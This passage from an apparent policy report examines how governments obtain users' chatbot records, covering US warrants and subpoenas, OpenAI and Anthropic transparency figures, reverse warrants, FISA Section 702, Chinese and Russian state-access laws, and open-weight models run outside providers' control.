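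The full headline of heise online's *Precedent* credits the ChatGPT data with identifying the administrator, but the criminal complaint, as Gizmodo describes it, suggests that the suspect's own remarks to the agent identified him. He had talked about places he had lived, his work for a military base and his hope of enlisting, though he was too heavy. Military recruiters confirmed the detail about his weight, and the clues led to a 36-year-old man who had worked on an American air base in Germany. Gizmodo also says that HSI did not ask OpenAI for identifying information, which conflicts with Pfefferkorn's account of the warrant. If Gizmodo is right, the spreadsheet could only have confirmed what the agents already believed.

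### What each kind of demand can obtain

American law requires the government to give more justification to obtain what a user wrote than to obtain the user's name. The table shows how OpenAI applies this requirement under the policy it adopted in January 2026.

| Demand | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative subpoena | The agency that wants the data | Account details |
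| Grand jury subpoena | Normally a prosecutor, in the grand jury's name | Account details |
| Search warrant | A judge, who must find probable cause | Prompts, answers and files |
| Emergency request | OpenAI, if it believes someone faces death or serious injury | Data needed to prevent the harm |
| Preservation request | No one outside the agency | A copy that OpenAI keeps for 90 days, or 180 with an extension, but does not hand over |

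A warrant requires probable cause, which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to expect that the search will turn up proof of a crime. It must also describe what the police may take. A preservation request requires neither, so an investigator can send one on the first day of a case and gather the evidence for a warrant afterwards. In South Korea, such a request in December 2024 might have saved OpenAI's copy of Lee Kwang-woo's questions.

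OpenAI tells users about a demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when someone is in danger. If a court imposes a gag order, OpenAI notifies the user once the order expires. Notice lets an innocent user challenge the demand, but it would also alert conspirators, who could then destroy their other records, so prosecutors investigating a plot would have good reason to seek a gag order. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would challenge a demand on behalf of a user who can't know about it.

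Anthropic has a similar rule on notice. It also encourages agencies that want a business customer's data to ask the customer directly. This makes sense for a fraud case in one department of a large company, but if the customer is a ministry and the minister is the suspect, the request would reach the plotters.

Suspects may also struggle to protect their chats as confidential legal material. Mondaq's *Can the Government Seize Your AI Prompts* describes two federal rulings from the same day. In New York, a judge held that a criminal defendant's Claude prompts were not privileged, partly because he had written them without his lawyer's direction and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to the government. In Michigan, a judge protected the ChatGPT prompts of a person preparing a civil case without a lawyer. A plotter who asks a chatbot whether a decree is lawful more closely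 resembles the New York defendant.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half, and 794 in the first half of 2026. The table gives OpenAI's figures for three of the four half-years from July 2024 to June 2026, along with Anthropic's most recent figures for comparison.

| Provider and period | Type | Requests | Requests that led to disclosure | Accounts |
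|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 (75%) | 114 |
| | Content | 13 | 10 (77%) | 17 |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 (65%) | 307 |
| | Content | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | – | – |
| | Content | 146 | – | – |
| | Emergency | 28 | – | – |
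| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 20 | 7 (35%) | 55 |
| | Content | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI counts only the accounts of people whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic seems to count everyone named in a request. For 2026, OpenAI's summary page gives totals without disclosure rates. Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of 2025, and as of 23 July 2026 it had not listed a report for the first half of 2026. Agencies sent Anthropic seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts in late 2025, so they were probably preparing more demands.

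Content requests tend to be narrow. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed an average of 1.4 accounts for each content request it answered, as one would expect if investigators usually had a particular person in mind. It disclosed nothing in response to nine of ten emergency requests. Neither company breaks its data down by crime, so the figures don't show how many requests concerned politics.

These totals exclude national-security orders because the government makes companies report those separately, in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 orders in the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Its report for late 2024 does not mention national-security orders. Anthropic publishes its range a year late and reported 0 to 99 for 2024. Since every range starts at zero, a reader can't tell whether either company has ever received such an order.

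### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, with email and rented computer storage in mind. It covers companies that carry electronic communications or store and process data for the public. A message typed to a chatbot has no human recipient, so a court could question whether it counts as a communication.

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that a conversation with an AI model is an electronic communication. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though the recipient is a computer. They have also treated search queries as content. Pfefferkorn cites two surveillance-law specialists, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who reach the same conclusion from the law's legislative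 history.

The federal government seems to agree, since HSI cited the Act in its sworn statement. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the citation from a template for email warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but that warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. xAI's policy is looser than OpenAI's. It lists a subpoena, a court order or a warrant without saying that content requires a warrant.

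If the Act did not apply, the Constitution might still require a warrant, but the Act would no longer limit a provider's freedom to volunteer users' messages. The provider could more easily report a plan for a bloodless takeover or give an opposition group's chats to a friendly government. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* adds that whether the Act applies could depend on how each chatbot service collects, stores and shares what users write.

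### Demands for everyone who typed a prompt

The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* explains that in an ordinary warrant, police name a suspect and ask for evidence, while in a reverse warrant they start with a piece of evidence and ask a company which of its users it fits. Police have used reverse warrants to get the names of people who were near a crime scene or typed a certain phrase into Google. HSI's warrant was also a reverse warrant, but an unusually precise one.

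A less precise demand would expose many innocent people. Pfefferkorn gives the example of police investigating an arson who ask for everyone who searched for the victim's address. The results might include the arsonist, but also party guests and someone delivering a pizza. If South Korean prosecutors had asked OpenAI for everyone who typed "martial law" on 3 December 2024, they would have received the names of many frightened citizens.

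The Supreme Court considered a reverse search for the first time in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police had ordered Google to find the phones within 150 metres at the time. Google's first answer covered 19 devices, and police eventually received three names. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It left the lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

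The ruling greatly weakened the government's older argument that people give up their privacy in anything they share with a company. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, find two questions in the court's reasoning: how sensitive the data is, and whether the user actually wanted the company to see or use it. Prompts are clearly sensitive. On the second question, a prosecutor could argue that chatbot users want the company's system to use their prompts, but people also want a map app to use their location, and the court protected that data.

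State courts had already disagreed about whether people have a privacy interest in their Google searches. Colorado's Supreme Court held in 2023 that they do, as Best Lawyers recounts, while Pennsylvania's took the opposite view. *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide from NACDL, the defence lawyers' association that litigated the case, argues that prompts deserve the same protection as searches and that courts should revisit rulings like Pennsylvania's.

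Even if prompts are protected, a judge could approve a reverse warrant for them. Laperruque and Ringrose describe two tests for such warrants. The stricter one would require police to have probable cause to suspect everyone in the results. The looser one, suggested by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, would require only that each person be a likely suspect or witness. If police found a distinctive sentence in a draft decree, a demand for the account that generated that sentence could pass the strict test. A demand for everyone who had asked how to dissolve parliament would fail both, since most of those people would be neither likely suspects nor likely witnesses.

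OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the account, which should rule out a demand for a list of unknown users. But the company was evidently able to find an account from its prompts, and Pfefferkorn infers that it could also produce a list of several accounts. Such demands might then become common, as location warrants did at Google. Once Google began complying with them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. It escaped them only by moving the data from its servers to users' phones. OpenAI can't fully do the same while the model runs on its servers, although it could keep the prompts for less time.

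### The order to keep deleted chats

A private lawsuit temporarily increased the amount of user data OpenAI kept. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of its articles. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu customers, or developers with zero data retention agreements.

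OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choices. In a forum discussion, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, one commenter suggested that the order should have covered only users suspected of infringement. Another replied that the newspaper would need OpenAI's data to identify them. Police seeking a reverse warrant similarly argue that they need a provider's data to identify suspects.

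OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and it went back to its normal deletion periods, though it still had to hold some of the data it had already set aside. HSI's agent was talking to the dark-web administrator in July and August 2025, so if the administrator had deleted his ChatGPT history that summer, OpenAI would probably still have had a copy. It is not publicly known whether any criminal investigator has obtained chats that survived only because of the order.

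### Foreign-intelligence orders under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives American intelligence agencies a much broader power over foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules once a year. The agencies then choose targets and direct providers to hand over the targets' communications, without a separate court order for each person. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

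Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved another year in March, and existing orders remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Providers must still comply, or the government can ask the court to hold them in contempt. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center for Justice and gives 17 March 2027 as the expected end of collection. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. If it does nothing, the agencies will generally have to persuade the court that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

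Section 702 covers the same kinds of company as the Stored Communications Act, and some others, so it probably covers AI providers. The agencies identify targets by email address or phone number, and people commonly sign up for ChatGPT with one or the other. An agency already reading a foreign general's email could therefore send the same address to OpenAI and ask for his chats, which might include things he would never put in an email.

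Section 702 collection could give the American government early warning of a coup abroad, because it continues as the target writes. But the agencies would have to be interested in the plotter already, and the government would decide whether to warn anyone in his country. Section 702 is a poor tool against a plot in Washington, because the agencies may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. They do collect Americans' messages to foreign targets, and the FBI searched the collected data for Americans 7,413 times in 2025. Congress is debating whether such searches should require a warrant.

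### Requests from other governments

Foreign prosecutors have a harder time getting user data from American providers. OpenAI may respond directly to a foreign prosecutor's demand if it would bind a company in the prosecutor's own country and is consistent with American law and international human rights norms. Otherwise the prosecutor must go through the American government, usually under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Some countries, however, have an agreement with the United States that lets their authorities approach American companies directly.

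Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have a contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorised by an Irish judge. A French or German investigator normally has to obtain one through Irish authorities.

The treaty route is particularly ill-suited to investigating a self-coup, because governments usually send these requests through a justice ministry, which may answer to the suspect. A minister could block the prosecutor's request by not forwarding it. The same procedure protects exiles when a government wants their chats, since an American official and a judge would normally review the request first. OpenAI's human rights condition gives it another reason to refuse, although the company decides for itself what human rights norms require.

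### Demands aimed at critics and organisers

American officials have used subpoenas to try to identify people who criticised the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation keeps a list of demands that Homeland Security has made to technology companies since early 2025. The targets include students who attended a pro-Palestinian protest, accounts that tracked immigration raids, and journalists who covered a protest at a church in Minnesota. Officials withdrew many of the demands after users went to court or companies objected. But Google gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement data on one of the students, Amandla Thomas-Johnson, and PayPal disclosed data on a racial justice organisation.

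Most of these were administrative subpoenas or summonses, which no judge approves. A company can refuse to comply unless a court orders it to, and the agency can't use them to get the content of messages, as another EFF page explains. They can still reveal a lot about a person. Common Dreams reports that Homeland Security asked Google for the time and length of each of one critic's online sessions, as well as his credit card, driver's licence and Social Security numbers. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics* reports that in at least two cases the Justice Department sought grand jury subpoenas, which signal a criminal investigation.

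EFF's list includes Google and Meta, which also run chatbots, but the listed demands concern social media, email, payment and phone accounts, not chatbot records. The list is only weak evidence that the government has not demanded chatbot records, because such cases usually come to light when a company tells the user, and only Reddit appears to publish a separate count of Homeland Security subpoenas. The 620 non-content requests OpenAI received could include some of these subpoenas.

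The use of chatbot records against critics is therefore feared but not yet documented. EFF worries about prompts such as "how to protect myself at a protest" and wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would resist a warrant based on prompts about protesting. Both concerns are reasonable given what officials have already asked of social media companies.

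Those companies came first because their users post in public under account names, and an official who dislikes a post can put the name in a subpoena. Officials have no such starting point with chatbot users, who post nothing. These powers therefore work better against people who criticise the government openly than against people who plot in secret.

### Why the suspicion usually comes first

An investigator applying for a warrant must name an account and have evidence from another source, such as an informant, a seized phone or a provider's referral. HSI had an undercover agent talking to its suspect, and the FBI already knew whose Grok prompts it wanted.

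A warrant can still produce new suspects once the first one is known. If that suspect is an aide drafting an emergency decree, the aide's chats might contain the name of the general who will supply the troops, or a pasted message from a judge who has agreed not to intervene. Investigators could use those details to seek warrants for their accounts. The first warrant might come from outside the federal government, since OpenAI accepts valid demands under local as well as federal law. A county prosecutor with one informant could therefore obtain the records of a plot that the Justice Department did not want to investigate.

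## Standing state access to AI records in China and Russia

Chinese providers must report unlawful use on their own initiative, and the police can require their help without a judge's approval. Russia requires online services on a state register to store users' messages and give the Federal Security Service (FSB), its main domestic security agency, access to them. In the United States, investigators usually need a suspect before a provider has to hand over anyone's chats.

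Published laws in China and Russia clearly permit state access to AI records. Russian law also requires a technical connection to registered services, but nobody appears to have documented one between a Chinese chatbot and the police. Discussions of both countries often infer from the laws alone that officials read everything and arrest people over it, which would need separate evidence. There appears to be no public case in which either government caught a political organiser through conversations with an AI model.

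### A leaflet on a Chinese chatbot

Suppose a woman in Chengdu asks Kimi, a chatbot made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to write a leaflet calling for a general strike until the Communist Party gives up power. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), users verify a mobile phone number when they register. Chinese phone companies must check their customers' identities, so the police could trace the number to her even if Moonshot never asked for her name. China's rules on AI-generated media also require identity checks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

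Software then screens the request. Asianet Newsable reported that when someone asked Alibaba's Qwen about events in Tiananmen Square on 3 June 1989, it returned a "Content Security Warning" about the input text. The filter evidently examined the question, not just the answer. On ByteDance's Doubao, human reviewers check material that software rates as high-risk, according to the Sina account 新浪乐迷公社 (2026), which cited only "public information".

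China's main rules come from the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI and the Cybersecurity Law. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The amendment renumbered many articles, so the duty to help the police, which older commentaries cite as Article 28, is now Article 30. The table follows the English texts in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

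| Stage | Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Cybersecurity Law, Article 26 | Phone, internet access, messaging and publishing companies must obtain users' true identity |
| Filtering | Interim Measures, Article 4 | Services must not produce banned content, such as incitement to subversion or separatism |
| Logs | Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | Companies must keep network logs for at least six months |
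| Unlawful use | Interim Measures, Article 14 | The provider must act against the user, store the records and report to the authorities |
| Investigations | Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Companies must give police and state security agencies technical support |
| Inspections | Interim Measures, Article 19 | The provider must explain its system and supply data and technical help |

Article 14 treats unlawful content and unlawful users separately. If the model produces banned content, the provider must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it. If a user engages in illegal activity, the provider must take measures such as warning the user, limiting functions or suspending service, and must keep the records and report the activity. A student's question about Tiananmen might set off the filter without counting as illegal activity. The leaflet almost certainly would count,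 because Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids using networks to incite subversion, and China's criminal law punishes both planning and attempting to overthrow the state.

The woman has not threatened to hurt anyone, so a reviewer applying OpenAI's test of imminent and credible harm would probably dismiss her case. Moonshot would have to report her. Chinese rules therefore cover peaceful seizures of power, which American referral rules tend to miss, but they also cover peaceful strike leaflets.

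Article 14 sets no deadline for the report and does not require providers to send it to the police. The report must go to the "relevant departments in charge", which could mean the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. How often providers report users and what the regulator does with the reports are not public.

### How much of the conversation survives

The six-month rule covers only logs of a network's operation and of security incidents, which need not include the text of a prompt. A company could keep the time of the woman's visit and her IP address, delete the leaflet, and arguably comply. But once the company discovers unlawful use, Article 14 requires it to store the relevant records.

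In practice the companies keep the text for their own purposes. Moonshot lists conversation content among its log data. DeepSeek (2026) says in its English privacy policy that it keeps users' inputs for as long as they have an account, and longer if needed to deal with a breach of its terms. ByteDance changed Doubao's policy in March 2024 to list dialogue content and search text among the data it collects, according to *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* (Hu, 2024).

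The woman could delete the conversation from her history, but Moonshot's policy sets no date by which the company must delete its own copy. Moonshot promises to keep personal information only as long as it is needed to provide the service, unless the law provides otherwise.

Moonshot and DeepSeek both store the data in China. Moonshot tells users it does not need their consent to process personal information when necessary for national security or criminal investigation, or "in response to instructions from government authorities". DeepSeek says it may "access, preserve, and share" data with law enforcement and public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary for certain purposes.

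DeepSeek's privacy policy is worded much like Anthropic's, which also relies on good faith, so privacy policies are poor evidence of how Chinese companies treat their users. American companies can refuse some demands until a court rules on them. OpenAI publishes how many demands it receives, but DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear to.

Chinese law protects users' conversations from some people. Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids providers from illegally retaining identifiable usage records or illegally giving them to others. That would stop a provider from selling the woman's chats to an advertiser, but a police request under Article 30 makes the disclosure legal. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law lets regulators use information from their cybersecurity work only to safeguard cybersecurity. This limit is probably weak in political cases, since the same law bans online subversion.

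In April 2026, five agencies issued further rules for AI companions and other services that simulate a personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules have been in force since 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must keep network logs, cooperate with inspections and avoid sharing conversations with third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the user agrees. If a user seems to be in mortal danger, the provider must contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules exclude question-answering services and work assistants, so they would not cover an official who used DeepSeek to draft a decree, but they might cover one who confided in an AI companion. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created agents from Doubao and Qwen shortly before the rules took effect (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*).

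### Do Chinese officials have a direct connection?

Foreign critics most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, whose Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with law. The anonymous website Are We Screwed concludes that DeepSeek "cannot legally refuse a request from Chinese intelligence". This goes somewhat further than the text, which formally requires the request to be lawful, but it is probably right in practice because a Chinese company would have little chance of defeating the security services in court.

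A duty to help on request is still different from a permanent connection. If state security officers have to ask Moonshot for the woman's chats, they first need her name, her number or some description of what they want. With a permanent connection, they could search for every draft leaflet that mentions a general strike.

In February 2025, researchers warned that code on DeepSeek's website could send user information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company (Tau, 2025, *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*). This does not prove that the code sent any information, or that an intelligence officer read anyone's prompts.

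There are better reasons to suspect close contact between the companies and the police. In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security announced plans to set up police offices inside major internet companies. Police rules in force since 2018 let officers enter a company's premises and server rooms and copy information related to an inspection. With that access, police may not need a live feed, although an inspection is slower and covers only what officers think to ask for.

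ByteDance's video app Douyin has shown how quickly a company can reach the police. Its round-the-clock suicide-prevention team responded within minutes to a young man's post and passed it to five police stations in the city of Huangshi. Officers worked out where he had filmed one of his videos and found him in a park in time to save him. *Zabavljanje sa AI partnerima* (2026) takes the story from a documentary that Douyin released through state media, so the company chose a case that made it look good. The case involved a social media post rather than a chatbot prompt, but ByteDance also runs the chatbot Doubao and could presumably use the same police contacts for it.

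The American government may also be able to read some Chinese users' prompts. In September 2026, China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic alleged that they had routed sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. If the allegation is true, some prompts that users thought they were sending to a Chinese company also reached an American one, and American investigators could demand them from it.

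### Who has been punished over chatbot use

Chinese police have punished people for publishing false stories made with AI. In May 2023, police in Gansu province said they had detained a man for using ChatGPT to write false reports of a deadly train crash, which he posted from several accounts. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes later cases, including a man in Henan who posted an AI-generated video of a car crash on Douyin. Police announced 14 cases on the same day, several involving AI. Most of the people received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

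Anyone could see those posts, so the police did not need the chatbot's records to find them. Much of the enforcement described in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, did not require such records either. Authorities removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts in a campaign against impersonation, false information, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. The report does not give the number of account holders, if any, whom the authorities noticed because of a private prompt.

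In at least one prosecution, investigators read users' private AI conversations to build a case against the developers. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two people behind the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit. According to Chinese press accounts, the evidence included thousands of conversation excerpts from 150 paying users. The case shows that police can collect and read such records in bulk when they investigate a provider.

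In August 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 wrote that the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI was possibly the first person jailed because of an AI company's report. Its journalists evidently did not know of an earlier Chinese case, but this is only weak evidence that none existed, because Chinese media can't freely report on political arrests.

The police would also have good reason to keep quiet about a plot they had found this way, because announcing the method would warn other plotters, and courts can hear state security cases in secret. Chinese courts have jailed people for remarks in private WeChat groups, so officials probably don't regard chatbot conversations as off limits. However, a WeChat group has other members who can report the speaker, and a chatbot conversation normally does not.

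### Russia's register

Russia keeps a register of services that its law calls "organisers of information dissemination". Amendments passed in 2016, known as the Yarovaya law after one of their sponsors, require these services to keep the content of users' messages for up to six months. The services also had to keep data on who communicated, and when, for one year, which appears to have risen to three years in January 2026. They must also install equipment that gives the FSB access and supply the keys to any encryption they control.

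The FSB has long had a similar arrangement with phone companies, through a system called SORM. Russian law requires officers to get a court order before they intercept what someone says, but they do not have to show it to the company. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that this direct access made the system particularly prone to abuse. A phone company that doesn't see the orders can't refuse unlawful ones or count how many people the FSB has listened to.

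Whether the register covers AI assistants depends on the meaning of "electronic messages". The legal definition includes services that receive, transmit, deliver or process such messages from internet users. A chatbot processes what its users write, so Yandex's Alice and GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, could fall under it. However, the drafters may have meant only messages between people. It is unclear whether either chatbot has its own entry in the register.

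The closest precedent is Yandex's smart-home system, which takes spoken commands in people's homes through the Alice voice assistant. According to Russian press reports, a Moscow court fined Yandex 10,000 roubles in 2025 for refusing to give the FSB round-the-clock access to the system. The refusal suggests that the FSB did not have this access at the time. A fine of little more than $100 would not deter a company of that size, but the authorities have harsher options, including blocking a service.

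Since September 2025, Russia has also fined people 3,000 to 5,000 roubles for deliberately searching for material on its official list of extremist works. The law's drafters mainly had search engines in mind, and it is unclear whether asking GigaChat to summarise a banned book would count. No prosecution based on a Russian chatbot's records appears to be public.

### What the governments say, and their critics

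Chinese officials present the rules on AI companions as a way to promote healthy development, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect individuals' rights, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Supporters of Russia's 2016 law presented it as a counterterrorism measure a few months after a bomb destroyed a Russian airliner over Egypt.

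These aims are at least partly genuine. Both countries have suffered terrorist attacks, and the young man in Huangshi is alive because a company contacted the police without waiting for an order. Critics in Canada wish OpenAI had done the same before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

The main difficulty is that the Chinese rules cover far more than violence. Article 4 of the Interim Measures lists terrorism alongside "harming the nation's image". A provider that builds a system to detect one can use it to detect the other, and the law requires it to act on both. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) warns about the use of AI to monitor people the authorities consider politically "sensitive". Its recent examples, Hong Kong's planned "City Brain" and an intelligence operation that misused Claude, add to the general concern but don't show that police search chatbot records.

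The European Court of Human Rights examined Russia's system of state access in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017, the FSB had asked Telegram for the means to decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do this without weakening encryption for everyone. The court ruled that storing everyone's communications, giving the security services direct access to them and requiring such decryption violated the right to privacy. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then, and the ruling has had no visible effect on its law.

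### Searching for people nobody suspects

Standing access lets officials search for people they do not yet suspect. Chinese providers do part of this search for them by looking for unlawful use and reporting it.

How well the search works depends heavily on whom the government wants to find. The monitor from the earlier example, which catches 90% of its targets and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other people, is poor at singling out plotters because they are so rare. Critics are much more common. If 1 in 1,000 of 300 million users were a critic, the same monitor would flag 270,000 critics and wrongly flag only about 30,000 other users.

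These numbers are invented, but the difference would be large under most plausible assumptions. A system can be quite good at finding dissidents even if it is nearly useless for detecting a coup. A government that doesn't have to justify each search can also tolerate more mistakes. It can send an officer to warn someone, or add them to a watch list, on evidence too weak to support a conviction.

### Users who leave or say less

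People tend to be careful about what they ask a service if they know the state can read it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Those readers were doing nothing illegal and had little reason to fear arrest. A Chinese user who must register with a traceable phone number has much more reason to be cautious. However, no comparable study of Chinese chatbots appears to exist.

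Some users turn to foreign AI services. The officer whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement kept status reports on an American service, beyond the reach of Chinese regulators. Many people in China use relay services, which pass their requests to foreign models that don't accept Chinese customers. The summary of *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a different figure from the headline, more than 10,800. Neither figure measures how many people are avoiding surveillance, because most relay customers may just want a better model.

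A relay also adds another company that may be able to read the conversation. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned developers in June 2026 about privacy breaches and illicit data trading by relay services. The warning is sensible, whatever the ministry's other motives, but if more people followed it, more of their prompts would stay with companies that have to answer to the ministry. Users can avoid both the relay and the Chinese provider by running an open-weight model on their own machine.

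If everyone knows the state can read a service's records, the state will therefore mostly catch users who are careless, angry or new to politics. This is a serious limitation for a government trying to detect a well-organised plot. It matters less to a government trying to prevent opposition, because a would-be organiser who is afraid to ask for help with a leaflet may never distribute one.

### Warnings that go to the security services

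Standing access helps a government only if the people who run it are loyal. Sun Lijun, a former Chinese vice-minister of public security, oversaw the police's domestic political security work. In 2022 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for bribery, stock-market manipulation and illegal possession of guns. The Party also accused him of forming a faction, though there is no public evidence that he planned a coup. Someone in his position could still have looked up what investigators knew about his allies, or made sure nobody acted on it.

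Good access also doesn't guarantee that a state will respond effectively. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his Wagner fighters towards Moscow. The FSB could already tap phone and internet traffic in Russia, and Western press reports said that it had learned of the plan shortly beforehand. The fighters still took over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and turned back only after negotiations.

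A Chinese provider that noticed the country's leader planning a self-coup would have a legal duty to report it to departments under that leader, and it could hardly take the evidence to an independent court or a free newspaper. The leader could also use the records to find out which judges, officers or officials were likely to resist.

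## Open-weight models run locally: what a provider loses and what traces remain

Mali's state intelligence service, the ANSE, uses a surveillance platform, Lakana 360, to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, built the platform with Claude, which did most of the engineering. The finished platform uses AI models that run on the agency's own premises. When Anthropic banned the consultant's account, the design work stopped, but the ANSE had already deployed the platform and could keep using it.

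According to Anthropic, Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It recognises a speaker's voice across SIM cards, flags people who use encryption, and infers secret meetings. An officer can enter any phone number and receive a written dossier. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the operator had the warrant check removed from the dossier tool. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, so its rulers have an obvious interest in detecting secret meetings.

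Anthropic could see how the consultant designed the platform, including the request to drop the warrant check, but not whose numbers the ANSE's officers later looked up. Some of the press coverage blurred this difference. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) led with the case, and *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l'utilisation de l'IA Claude* (Traoré, 2026) reported that the agency was using Claude to monitor the SIM cards. If that were right, Anthropic's ban would have disabled the monitoring.

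A ban can do more when the finished product depends on the hosted model. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user was building a platform that sent Claude social media posts from Iran and the Gulf, about 25 at a time, and had it sort the writers by location, social group and politics. Anthropic could see who was being monitored as well as how the platform was designed, and the ban removed a working part of the platform during its pilot. The company could presumably have replaced Claude with a local model, but only after rebuilding and testing that part.

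### Who holds the records under four arrangements

Users can run an open-weight model on their own machine or on someone else's. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the leading open-weight model in late 2026, has instructions for using it through outside hosts, on Google's computers, or on one's own hardware. The table compares these options with a provider's own service.

| Arrangement | Who receives the prompts | What other companies hold | Who could notice misuse |
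|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | The provider | Payment records | The provider |
| Open-weight model at a third-party host | The host | Payment records; the model's developer gets nothing | The host |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | The customer, on a cloud company's machines | The cloud company has the customer's name, payments, hours of use and volume of traffic | Mainly the customer's own staff |
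| Open-weight model on owned hardware | The owner | Sellers have purchase records; the download site may have a log | The owner's staff, or police who seize the machine |

When a plotter uses an open-weight model through a third-party host, a company still holds the prompts, as it does with ChatGPT. But two such hosts, Fireworks and Together, do not appear to publish threat-intelligence reports, so plots that pass through them may be less likely to come to light than plots on ChatGPT.

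The host's country largely determines which government can demand the records. If a customer uses Kimi on Moonshot's own service, Chinese law requires Moonshot to report unlawful use. If the customer uses the same model through an American host, Moonshot receives no records and American investigators can seek a warrant. Moonshot has a commercial reason to release the weights, because other companies can then supply the computers. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the earlier Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

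A cloud company that rents out servers does not normally review what its customers' software does. But a customer's chat logs may be stored on the company's disks, and a court could order the company to hand over a copy. Whether anyone could read the copy depends on who holds the encryption keys, and some hosted services prevent even the company that runs them from reading customers' data.

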